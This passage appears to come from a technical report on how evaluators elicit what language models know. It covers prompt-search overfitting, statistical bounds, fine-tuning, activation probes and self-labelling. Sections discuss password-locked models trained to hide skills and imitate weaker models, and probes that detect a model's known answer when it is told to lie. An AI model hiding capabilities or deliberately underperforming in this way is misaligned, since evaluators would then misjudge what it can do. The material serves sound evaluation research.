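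The instruction to exhaust prompt techniques is a version of the coverage rule. The summary gives no number of prompts at which to stop and does not mention flat curves or agreement between searches. It does include looking for egregious failures, which means finding out why a prompt fails, and none of the three rules includes that. Someone who looks only at scores might try a hundred prompts without discovering that the grader could not read the answers.

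Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe the institute's practice on question-answer tests in more detail. The team draws solved examples from a training set, tunes its techniques on a validation set and scores the final choice on a test set. It averages about five answers per question and searches separately for each model. It spends more effort when new techniques appear, when a model comes from an unfamiliar family, or when early results suggest that the model may beat the previous best. The last rule makes sense for finding dangerous capabilities, but it could distort comparisons between models, because the team spends less effort on those that look weak at first.

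In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more. It also asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, which would let a reader see how large the search was.

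The small number of held-out questions is a serious problem for expert-level tests. Holding out 25% of GPQA Diamond for the final score leaves only about 50 questions, which gives a standard error of 6.5 points at 70% accuracy. That is too large to reliably detect the two or three points that a tenfold longer search might add. On such small tests, writing more questions will often improve the estimate of the ceiling more than trying more prompts.

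## When prompt search overfits

A search keeps the prompt that scores best on the questions it uses, but that prompt may score well for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. It may have done well on those questions by chance, or it may steer the model towards answers that are common in the test. If the search can write a new prompt for every question, it may find text that pushes the model into the right answer, just as other text would push it into a wrong one. Testing on fresh questions exposes a prompt that did well by chance, but not one that favours common answers, because the same answers are common in any sample from the same source. It also doesn't expose the problem with a search per question, which can push the model towards whatever answers the key contains.

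### The luckiest of fifty prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 prompts on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and reports the best score, and that every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 198), or 3.5 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will score about 68% even though it is no better than the rest.

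Real scores are not independent, because a hard question tends to defeat every prompt. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

2.25 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, the best prompt scores about 64%. Luck shared by all the prompts still affects the result, but only as much as it would in a test with a single prompt.

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can use a bound that holds for any correlation. For one prompt fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n questions exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). For K prompts, the chance that at least one score does so is at most K times as large. Setting this to a small probability d and solving for t gives

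t = √(ln(K/d) / (2n))

With probability 1 − d, no prompt on the list, including the winner, scores more than t above its true accuracy. The table compares t at d = 0.05 with the expected inflation for 50 prompts at 60% accuracy.

| Questions | Expected inflation, independent scores | Expected inflation, correlation 0.7 | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 7.8 points | 4.3 points | 13.2 points |
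| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 1.9 points | 5.9 points |

The margin grows slowly with K, the number of prompts. On 198 questions, it is 13.2 points for 50 prompts and 17.6 points for 10,000. But K must include every prompt the search could have produced. If an optimiser writes each prompt after seeing earlier results, K is far larger than the number of prompts it tried.

Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the inflation without any formula. On a small test, the evaluator can divide the questions into five parts, search for the best prompt on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The average score uses all 198 questions, but it measures the search procedure rather than any one prompt, since each round may pick a different prompt.

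### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

Prompt search requires questions with known answers. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tests how well prompt selection works when very few are available. In what the paper calls "true few-shot learning", the evaluator has only a handful of solved examples and must use them both as examples in the prompt and to choose the prompt. Many earlier few-shot results did not meet this standard, because researchers had tuned the wording on large sets of labelled questions.

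The test covered nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, and 41 types of fact from LAMA. Each type had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. Perez and colleagues compared two ways of choosing:

- Cross-validation puts four examples in the prompt and measures how probable the model finds the answer to the fifth. Each example takes a turn as the fifth.
- Minimum description length shows the examples one at a time and measures how well the model predicts each answer from the examples before it.

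Both methods barely beat choosing a prompt at random. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and the prompts they chose scored 5–7 points below the best. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Its choice for that model was occasionally far worse than average.

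The comparison is slightly unfair to both methods. Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best prompt using the same 120 or so test facts they scored it on, so luck probably inflated its score. If 12 prompts all had a true accuracy of 40%, and their scores had a correlation of 0.7, the best would still appear to be 4 points above the average. Some of the gap between the methods and the best prompt was therefore probably due to chance.

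An evaluator faces the same problem, without even the five labelled examples, on questions that nobody can grade. If a model gives different answers to an open problem in chemistry under two prompts, the evaluator has no answer key to tell which prompt worked better. Lu and colleagues' method of preferring prompts that produce balanced answers doesn't help, because an open problem has no set of labels to balance. The evaluator has to tune the prompt on questions with known answers and hope that it also works on the questions without them.

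Using many labelled questions to find a prompt does not in itself invalidate a lower bound. Perez and colleagues wanted to know how few examples a model needs to learn a task, so for them every label used in tuning counts toward that number. An evaluator who wants to find out what a model already knows can use any number of labels in the search, provided the prompt does not supply the answers.

### Prompts that fit the commonest answers

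A prompt can bring in information about the answers without naming any of them. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, showed this with BERT-large and the LAMA facts. They replaced the subject of each sentence with a gap, so that BERT had to complete "… was born in …" without knowing who was meant. Its predictions then depended only on the prompt. They compared these predictions with the actual distribution of answers in the test, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(y) is the share of test questions with answer y and q(y) is the probability that BERT gives to y when the subject is hidden, the usual formula is

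Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If 60% of the answers are London and 40% are Paris, a prompt that makes BERT give London 10% and Paris 90% has a divergence of 0.75.

The more accurate prompts were also closer to the distribution of answers. Hand-written prompts had an accuracy of 30.4% and a divergence of 12.3 from that distribution, compared with 39.5% and 10.4 for prompts mined from Wikipedia and 40.4% and 10.3 for those found by the AutoPrompt search. In the examples below, x is the subject and y is the answer.

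| Type of fact | Prompt | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.0% | 24.7 |
| Citizenship | x returned to y | 43.6% | 6.3 |
| Place of work | x used to work in y | 11.0% | 19.1 |
| Place of work | x was born in y | 40.3% | 2.2 |
| Kind of thing | x is a y | 30.2% | 23.0 |
| Kind of thing | x is a small y | 52.6% | 14.0 |

The prompt "was born in" nearly quadrupled the score on where people worked, even though it describes where they were born. BERT may have predicted large cities more often with this prompt. It may also have predicted people's birthplaces, which would often be right because many people work where they were born. Those answers would reflect real knowledge, but of birthplaces rather than workplaces.

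Cao and colleagues built a second test with the same 41 types of fact, in which each possible answer within a type was correct equally often. With the hand-written prompts, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. BERT kept giving the popular answers. Its five most frequent predictions for each type of fact covered 52% of the questions, although the five most frequent correct answers covered only 8%.

They go too far in concluding that earlier results mainly measured how well prompts fitted the test. Always giving the most common answer would have scored only 1.7% on the balanced test, so BERT must have known many of the facts behind its 16.5%. The fall in accuracy also overstates how much of the original score came from guessing, because a balanced test contains more obscure answers, which BERT probably knew less well.

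Testing on held-out questions does not solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts using facts separate from the test facts, but the most common answers were much the same in both sets.

In 2021, Zhong, Friedman and Chen proposed a control for prompt search, which was to run the same search on a network with the same design but random weights. Such a network has learned no facts, so any gain over blind guessing must come from patterns in the labelled answers. They concluded that existing search methods, including their own, did exploit such patterns. But the control can miss some cases, because a phrase like "returned to" makes large countries more likely answers only in a model that has learned from real text. A search could therefore exploit the phrase in a trained network but not in a random one. Hiding the subject, as Cao and colleagues did, tests the trained model directly.

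Prompt search is most likely to overfit when a few answers account for much of the test. The risk should be small on expert-level questions with written answers, where few answers repeat. On multiple-choice tests, a prompt might still raise the score by making the model favor a letter that is correct more often than the others, and shuffling the options prevents this.

### Forcing the next word

Searching for a separate prompt for each question is riskier, because the search can target a single answer. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how far a short prompt can control the next token in three open models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. The prefix did not have to make sense.

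The search found a prompt that made the model produce the token that actually came next in Wikipedia at least 97% of the time. It also succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model initially ranked as most likely. For targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7B. Adding four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. These success rates are lower limits, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

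Short prompts can therefore force almost any plausible next word, though not every word in the vocabulary. Plausible wrong answers to a factual question will usually be among the model's top 75 tokens, so a search could elicit most of them as easily as the right one. This makes it useless to define a model's knowledge as whatever it says under some prompt, because the model would then count as knowing both that the capital of Australia is Canberra and that it is Sydney.

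This is possible because, by a rough count, a short prompt can carry far more information than it takes to pick out an answer. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token can carry 16 bits and ten can carry 160, while picking one answer from a hundred takes fewer than seven bits. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far added tokens can change the output of a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. The limit rises in proportion to the number of added tokens, so it constrains long prompts less. Their experiments covered only single-token answers and small models, and longer answers may be harder to force.

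Readable text can also reveal an answer without stating it. Cao and colleagues gave BERT a related passage before each question and found that the passage helped mainly when it contained the answer. When they blanked out the answer, BERT still improved on questions where it could work out the missing word from the rest of the passage. An evaluator who checks only whether the answer appears in the prompt would miss these cases.

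### Restricting the search by meaning

Yin and colleagues built their rule that a prompt must keep the question's meaning into the search itself. Their method starts from an ordinary wording and makes small changes that lower

Φ(X) = L(X, A) + λ₁ R(X, Q) + λ₂ δ(X)

Here X is the prompt, Q the original question and A the known answer. L is small when the model is likely to produce A. R measures how far the model's internal representation of X has moved from that of Q, and δ keeps X close to real tokens. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two penalties.

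The table gives results for LLaMA 2 on false facts and on true facts from ParaRel, a collection that words each fact in several ways. In the first two rows, a fact counts if any of the available wordings elicits it.

| Method | True facts elicited | False facts elicited |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, any wording | 54.8% | 3.3% |
| Few-shot, any wording | 67.0% | 9.3% |
| Search restricted by meaning | 71.4% | 3.4% |
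| AutoPrompt, no restriction on meaning | not reported | 88.4% |

Restricting the search greatly reduced the share of false answers it could elicit. AutoPrompt made LLaMA 2 produce 88.4% of the false answers, while the restricted search elicited hardly more than ordinary paraphrases did. Across four models, AutoPrompt elicited 33% to 92% of them and the restricted search 3% to 5%.

False facts are a lenient test, however, because knowing the true answer makes a false one harder to elicit from a model. There is no comparable obstacle when the model doesn't know the answer. Yin and colleagues partly address this with a second set of questions, based on a dataset for testing how models handle new knowledge. The restricted search elicited none of the answers, but neither did plain zero-shot questions, so those answers may have been very hard to produce.

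The prompts themselves give more reason for doubt. Human judges found that they kept the original meaning in only 80–86% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", and the model answered "indigo". The new wording reveals that the answer is a dye, though Yin and colleagues present it as giving the model room to reason. GPT-2, the weakest of the four models, also had the largest gain. Its score rose from 18.2% with any ordinary zero-shot wording to 47.7%, and its prompts kept their meaning least often. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2 holds many facts but is very sensitive to wording, although prompts that forced the answers would produce the same pattern.

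The effect on LLaMA 2 is probably moderate. The judges found that 83.3% of prompts for this model kept their meaning. If that rate held for all its successful prompts and the rest counted as failures, its score would fall from 71.4% to about 59%, which is still above the 54.8% from ordinary zero-shot wordings. The method therefore probably finds some real knowledge that paraphrases miss, but its score is too high to use as a lower bound. A stricter version would also search for prompts that elicit a plausible wrong answer to each question, and count the fact as known only if the right answer was clearly easier to elicit.

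Because the search needs the right answer before it starts, it cannot help with a question that nobody can grade.

### Bounds based on the prompt itself

When one prompt serves for all the questions, theory can limit how much the search has overfitted. The bound for a fixed list of prompts treats them all alike. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives a tighter guarantee to prompts that seemed likely before the search. For a chosen prompt θ, with probability 1 − d,

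error on new questions ≤ error on search questions + √((ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(n/d) + 2) / (2n − 1))

P(θ) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt before the search begins. A short, natural sentence has a fairly high P(θ), so the margin is small. A string of odd tokens has a very low P(θ) and a wide margin, because a search that can produce such strings has many more ways to fit the questions by chance.

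For a 20-token prompt whose tokens each have a typical probability of 10%, the margin on 198 questions is 38 points with d at 0.05. The bound for a fixed list, applied to every possible 20-token sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000, would give a margin of 77 points. Even 38 points is too wide to be useful on a test of this size.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. For hand-written prompts on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the error was 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on new ones, and the bound was 31.9%. When they gave some training images random labels, accuracy fell on both training and test images, so the search could not memorise the wrong labels. But prompt search can overfit when labelled data are scarce. With only 20 images for each of ten classes, it reached a training error of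 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, and the bound rose to 63%. The bound also assumes that the model never saw the labelled data during its training, which is difficult to check.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to tighten the bound for small datasets. They calculated the probability of each prompt after a short text that introduced it as a prompt about detecting hate speech, which makes relevant wording more likely. They then used roughly 150 to 300 labelled comments to search for Gemini 2.0 Flash prompts with either the highest accuracy or the lowest bound.

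| Prompt | Error on search comments | Error on new comments | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5% | 14.5% | 150% |
| Found by aiming for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Found by aiming for the bound: "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

Searching for an accurate prompt produced a long sentence about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm. Compared with the hand-written prompt, it halved the error on the comments used in the search but made almost no difference on new ones. Of the three prompts, the short question had the lowest error on new comments, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not be better. A bound of 47% is also not very informative when the actual error is 11%. If two prompts have similar scores, the shorter and more natural one is the safer choice.

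Yu and colleagues linked the number of questions needed directly to the length of the prompt. They count a question as solved if the model gives the right answer at least a set probability. For all prompts of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, with probability 1 − d, the share solved in a sample of N questions differs from the true share by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/d))) / √N

The number of questions must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. For 20-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a margin of 10 points, the formula requires about 195,000 questions. Akinwande and colleagues used a simpler method in 2023, counting every possible prompt, which requires about 12,000 for a one-sided guarantee. The 2026 paper describes its result as the first on generalisation for prompting, which overlooks this earlier work.

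Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some transformers and some sets of questions, a long enough prompt can make the model answer nearly every question in the sample correctly and almost no others. By their formula, 74 tokens are enough to produce a 90-point gap between accuracy on a sample of 198 questions and accuracy on other questions. A prompt of that length could encode the answers, since 198 four-option answers take 396 bits and 25 tokens from a vocabulary the size of Falcon's can carry 400. However, the proof uses a transformer built to read such codes, and ordinary models may have no prompts that work this way.

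Prompt length also doesn't cause overfitting when there is no search. If someone writes a 500-token prompt before seeing any of the test questions, its score is as trustworthy as a short prompt's. These bounds limit how much a search could have fitted to the test questions by choosing among prompts of a given length.

### How much of the gain survives

Measured gaps are much smaller than the bounds allow. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. They showed GPT-5 which questions each revision had fixed or broken, including those in the validation set used to compare the prompts, but never showed it the test questions. The table shows how many points accuracy changed from the original prompt to the one the search returned.

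| Test | GPT-4o mini, validation | GPT-4o mini, test | GPT-4.1 mini, validation | GPT-4.1 mini, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (a rule of evidence) | +12.0 | −2.0 | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| MMLU (six subjects) | +5.5 | +2.0 | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | +15.8 | +4.8 | +14.3 | +23.8 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | +13.3 | +10.5 | +23.3 | +26.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | not run | not run | +6.2 | −3.3 |

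Seventeen runs, counting each MMLU subject separately, returned a revised prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, so the test gain was about 66% of the validation gain. On MMLU, the average gains were 2.9 points in validation and 2.6 in testing, and on the other benchmarks they were 15.0 and 8.9.

Luck alone could explain most of the loss. If three prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, the one that scores highest on 25 validation questions will overstate its accuracy by 7.8 points on average, or by 4.2 points if the prompts' scores correlate at 0.7. The gap outside MMLU was 6.1 points. The 66% depends on the size of the validation sets and on how many prompts the search compared, so it should not be used as a general discount. Mitra and Mahmud also ran each search only once in the main results, and the test sets had 30 to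 66 questions.

Letting the optimiser see the test questions inflated the score much more. In a separate check, accuracy was 95.3% when the feedback included the test questions and 73.4% when it did not. An evaluator who tuned and scored on the same questions would have overstated accuracy by about 22 points.

The revised prompts also lost some correct answers. On the hearsay test, GPT-4.1 mini got seven questions right with the new prompt that it had missed with the old one, but missed six that it had previously got right, for a net gain of one. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs.

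Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o. A search that kept the two best prompts at each step raised the score on reasoning questions from 40% to 80% on the development set and from 20% to 50% on the test set. The development set had five questions and the test set ten, so the scores rose by two and three questions, which is too little data to show overfitting, although Taneja takes the smaller test gain as a sign of it.

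Small samples also make it hard to tell which prompt is best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on random subsets of GSM8K and MMLU, using three small open models. With 200 questions per subset, pairs of subsets agreed on the best prompt only 0–30% of the time. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each of the five subsets had a different best prompt. The full rankings were more stable, with average rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.91.

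Such disagreement does little harm to a lower bound, since it occurs mainly among prompts of similar quality, and any of them would give about the same score on fresh questions. It matters more when an evaluator claims that a particular wording is better. Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest value of

mean score − z × s / √K

where s is the standard deviation of a prompt's scores over K subsets and z sets the penalty for unstable scores. With z at 1, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 22.8% to 31.2% when each subset had 50 questions, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% with 100. On MMLU it made little consistent difference, so repeated subsets are no substitute for more questions.

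### Prompts that fail on harder questions

A prompt can do well on fresh questions from the same source as its tuning questions and still do badly on related questions of another kind. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this prompt distributional overfitting and measures it as the model's loss on the new kind of question minus its loss on the tuning questions. Overfitting occurs when further tuning lowers the loss on the tuning questions but widens this gap.

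Fu and colleagues attribute overfitting to optimisers that respond to each error by adding another rule. In an object-counting task, a broad rule tells the model to list every item before giving a total, while a narrow rule tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables. The narrow rule may fix an error in the tuning set and may help on new questions that include tomatoes, but it is useless for counting furniture. Fu and colleagues describe a prompt's inefficiency as its length in tokens multiplied by the average narrowness of its rules. Their optimiser cannot measure narrowness exactly, so it uses a language model to judge whether each revision has made the prompt narrower.

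Their method discards corrections that seem tied to single examples and shortens prompts that have grown too long. On related but different reasoning tasks, it improved accuracy by up to 11.8% over TextGrad and up to 16.5% over REVOLVE, two earlier optimisers that lack these controls.

A prompt tuned on textbook problems may contain narrow rules that keep the model from using what it knows on research problems. This kind of overfitting makes a score too low, whereas a lucky prompt makes it too high. The score is still a valid lower bound once corrected for guessing, but it may be lower than a plain prompt would have given. If the research problems have known answers, the evaluator can run both prompts on some of them, keep the better prompt, and score it on the rest. If they don't, the best available check is to tune on easy questions with known answers and compare the two prompts on the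 hardest questions that someone can still grade.

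## Checking the prompted ceiling by other means

A prompt search can level off well below what a model knows, because every prompt in it may miss the same answers. An evaluator can check for this by lightly training the model, reading its activations, or having it label its own examples. These methods also make errors, but often for different reasons than prompting does.

### A flat curve with facts missing

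A flat curve can mislead, as the Wikipedia tests by Calderon and colleagues show. They compared questions worded like the source text with more natural rewordings and found no significant difference in performance in any of 104 statistical tests. An evaluator who tried such rewordings would probably see little improvement and stop. Yet the strongest models failed to recall many facts that they could reproduce from the source passage, and even with reasoning they missed 11–12%.

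The gap was widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those it could reproduce. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Specialist facts are usually obscure, so a flat curve is probably least trustworthy on expert-hard questions.

One cause may be the way an answer starts. In the first-token tests by Sok and colleagues, the cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked the right first token second to fifth, and less than a third when it had ranked that token below the top thousand. Rewording the question might move a second-ranked token into first place, but it is unlikely to do the same for a token ranked so low.

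Sok and colleagues tried to separate recognition from the information in the cue by comparing the correct start of an answer with wrong starts of the same answer type and prior probability. The models continued the correct start more confidently, even when it was not among their leading candidates. But trying different first characters without knowing the answer helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong start higher.

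### Models locked with a password

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples, can bring out a skill that prompts miss. Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model certainly has a hidden skill, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created some in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

In one set of definitions, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets the model to do so. For translation from French, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that elicits it.

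Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated a Pythia model with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the models' performance with the password, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because an example with a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. On a task of explaining errors in code, the models improved quickly but never matched their performance with the password.

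The MMLU test shows most clearly how prompts can fail. Each prompt included a correctly solved example, but the locked model had learned to answer badly anyway. An evaluator using this few-shot prompt would have underestimated the model, while training it on a few hundred examples recovered most of its ability. However, Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts, so a thorough prompt search might also have unlocked the model.

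Fine-tuning on one part of a locked subject often unlocked the rest. In mathematics, demonstrations from a single category or difficulty level worked as well as a mixture, even when each category had its own password. On MMLU, results varied by subject. Demonstrations from a domain outside the lock were not very effective.

Few people can write good demonstrations for expert-hard questions. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often erred, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many demonstrations they saw. An evaluator who can recognise a correct answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the model imitated Pythia and produced too few correct answers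 to reward.

### Planted and natural hiding

A natural failure may be harder to undo than the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained most of the hidden skills to a high level, which may have made them easier to recover. The lock also followed a simple rule, whereas natural failures may depend on the prompt in complicated ways. In a test with very small models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the models were trained with the lock from the start as when it was added later.

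Success in fine-tuning password-locked models does not show that fine-tuning would recover isolated facts. A password lock hides a whole skill at once, so fine-tuning on a few examples can restore all of it. If a model fails to recall one obscure name, however, the failure may be specific to that name, and training on other names may not help.

A model's capabilities can be hidden even when nobody trained it to hide them. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note many cases in which people elicited previously hidden capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

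### Drawing out or teaching

A fine-tuned model may also improve because the training taught it something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that fine-tuning does not automatically count as elicitation, since very good demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

When testing isolated facts, the evaluator can largely avoid teaching the model the answers by training and testing on different facts. Examples about other compounds don't reveal when a particular compound was discovered. They can still teach the model which answers are common, so the evaluator should repeat the training with the answers shuffled among the questions and see how much of the gain remains. The problem is harder to avoid with questions the model can work out, because a training example may teach a method that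 also works on the test questions.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training. Before each update, they record the loss on the next example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

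EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average loss of the finished model θ* on new questions. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. The table shows three invented cases with 100 four-option questions, where a blind guess gives a loss of 2 bits per question.

| Case | Loss on each new example | Total over 100 examples | 100 × final test loss | EDL |
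|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge drawn out | 2 bits for the first five, then 0.5 | 57.5 | 50 | 7.5 bits |
| Knowledge taught | falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.5 | 125 | 50 | 75 bits |
| Random answers | stays at 2 bits | 200 | 200 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, but the second took ten times as much information from the examples. The third learned nothing that applies to new questions.

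*Bits That Count* reports the same contrast in real models, across tasks that include arithmetic and science questions. Teaching a model took orders of magnitude more information than eliciting comparable performance, and a single example was sometimes enough to elicit it. But no fixed number of bits separates teaching from eliciting. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can resolve many bits of uncertainty about a rule, and that loss drops early because the model learns the answer format, not a new capability.

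Another clue is how many parameters training has to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. Such small numbers of parameters have little room for new facts, though they might still encode a format or a rule.

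A better test compares the suspected hidden behaviour with behaviours the model probably lacks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, which has a known tendency to express distress. Training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on brought out about as much distress as training all of them. Teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25% of them. These controls are habits rather than facts, and Gemma can presumably write Greek already, so neither percentage is a threshold for factual knowledge. An evaluator could apply the same idea to facts by measuring how much training it takes to teach the model invented ones.

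### Reading answers inside the model

A classifier trained on a model's activations can test whether the model recognises an answer that it does not give. Gekhman and colleagues compared how often such a classifier and the model's output probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one. They measured external knowledge in three ways: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the classifier ranks clearly more pairs correctly than the best of these measures.

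Gekhman and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from each model and generated one more by always choosing the most likely token. If the reference answer was not among these, they added it.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer ranked higher in three of these pairs by the probability of writing each answer, in five by the true-or-false question, and in all eight by the classifier.

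The average relative gap of 40% between internal and external knowledge refers to these ranking scores. It does not mean that the models held 40% more facts than a good prompt could draw out. Both scores also come from lists that include the right answer, so they measure recognition more than recall.

Correct answers that were never sampled are stronger evidence of a limit on what sampling can reveal. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On about 16% of those, or 9% of all questions, the classifier still ranked the right answer first. Random ranking would do as well only with about five distinct wrong answers per question, and a thousand attempts at a hard question usually produce more.

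This knowledge was difficult to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

### Whether the classifier adds knowledge

A trained classifier may add knowledge that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on separate questions, so it could not learn, for example, who married a particular person. They also trained it mostly on questions the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the model.

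This does not rule out every shortcut. If many of the wrong samples are invented names, a classifier could find the right answer by recognising a real record label, without linking it to the artist in question. A stricter test would use the right answers to other questions as the wrong options, so every option would be real.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a method with less capacity to learn. Using multiple-choice questions whose answers the model knows, it subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the average for the right ones. The difference gives a direction in the model's activations. On a new question, the option furthest along this direction is taken to be the one the model recognises.

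Dingeto also tested whether the model uses this direction. Adding it to the activations for a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The reading therefore reflects something that affects the model's answers, not only a pattern an outside classifier can find.

When eight models were told to give wrong answers, Dingeto could still identify the option they recognised 70–87% of the time. But these results do not show that the method can find knowledge that ordinary prompts miss, because Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly when asked normally. On the other questions, the method found the right option about 30% of the time in most models, or only about 7% after correcting for guessing among four options. Either these models had little hidden knowledge of such questions or the method could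 not detect it.

### Letting the model label its own examples

Fine-tuning and classifiers usually need correct answers, which may not exist for the hardest questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has a base model label its own examples. Each example is a claim that the model must judge true or false, such as "This solution is correct". ICM looks for a set of labels D with a high score on

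U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The first part is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem as correct. α sets the balance between the two parts.

An invented case with two arithmetic problems, each with one right and one wrong answer, shows why the second part is needed. Suppose the model can predict each correct label from the other three with a probability of 90%. The logarithms then add up to −0.42. If every answer is labelled "true", each label might have a probability of 95%, for a better total of −0.21, even though half the labels are wrong. Only the rule against contradictions excludes this solution. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their method also repairs them directly:

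1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the examples labelled so far.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

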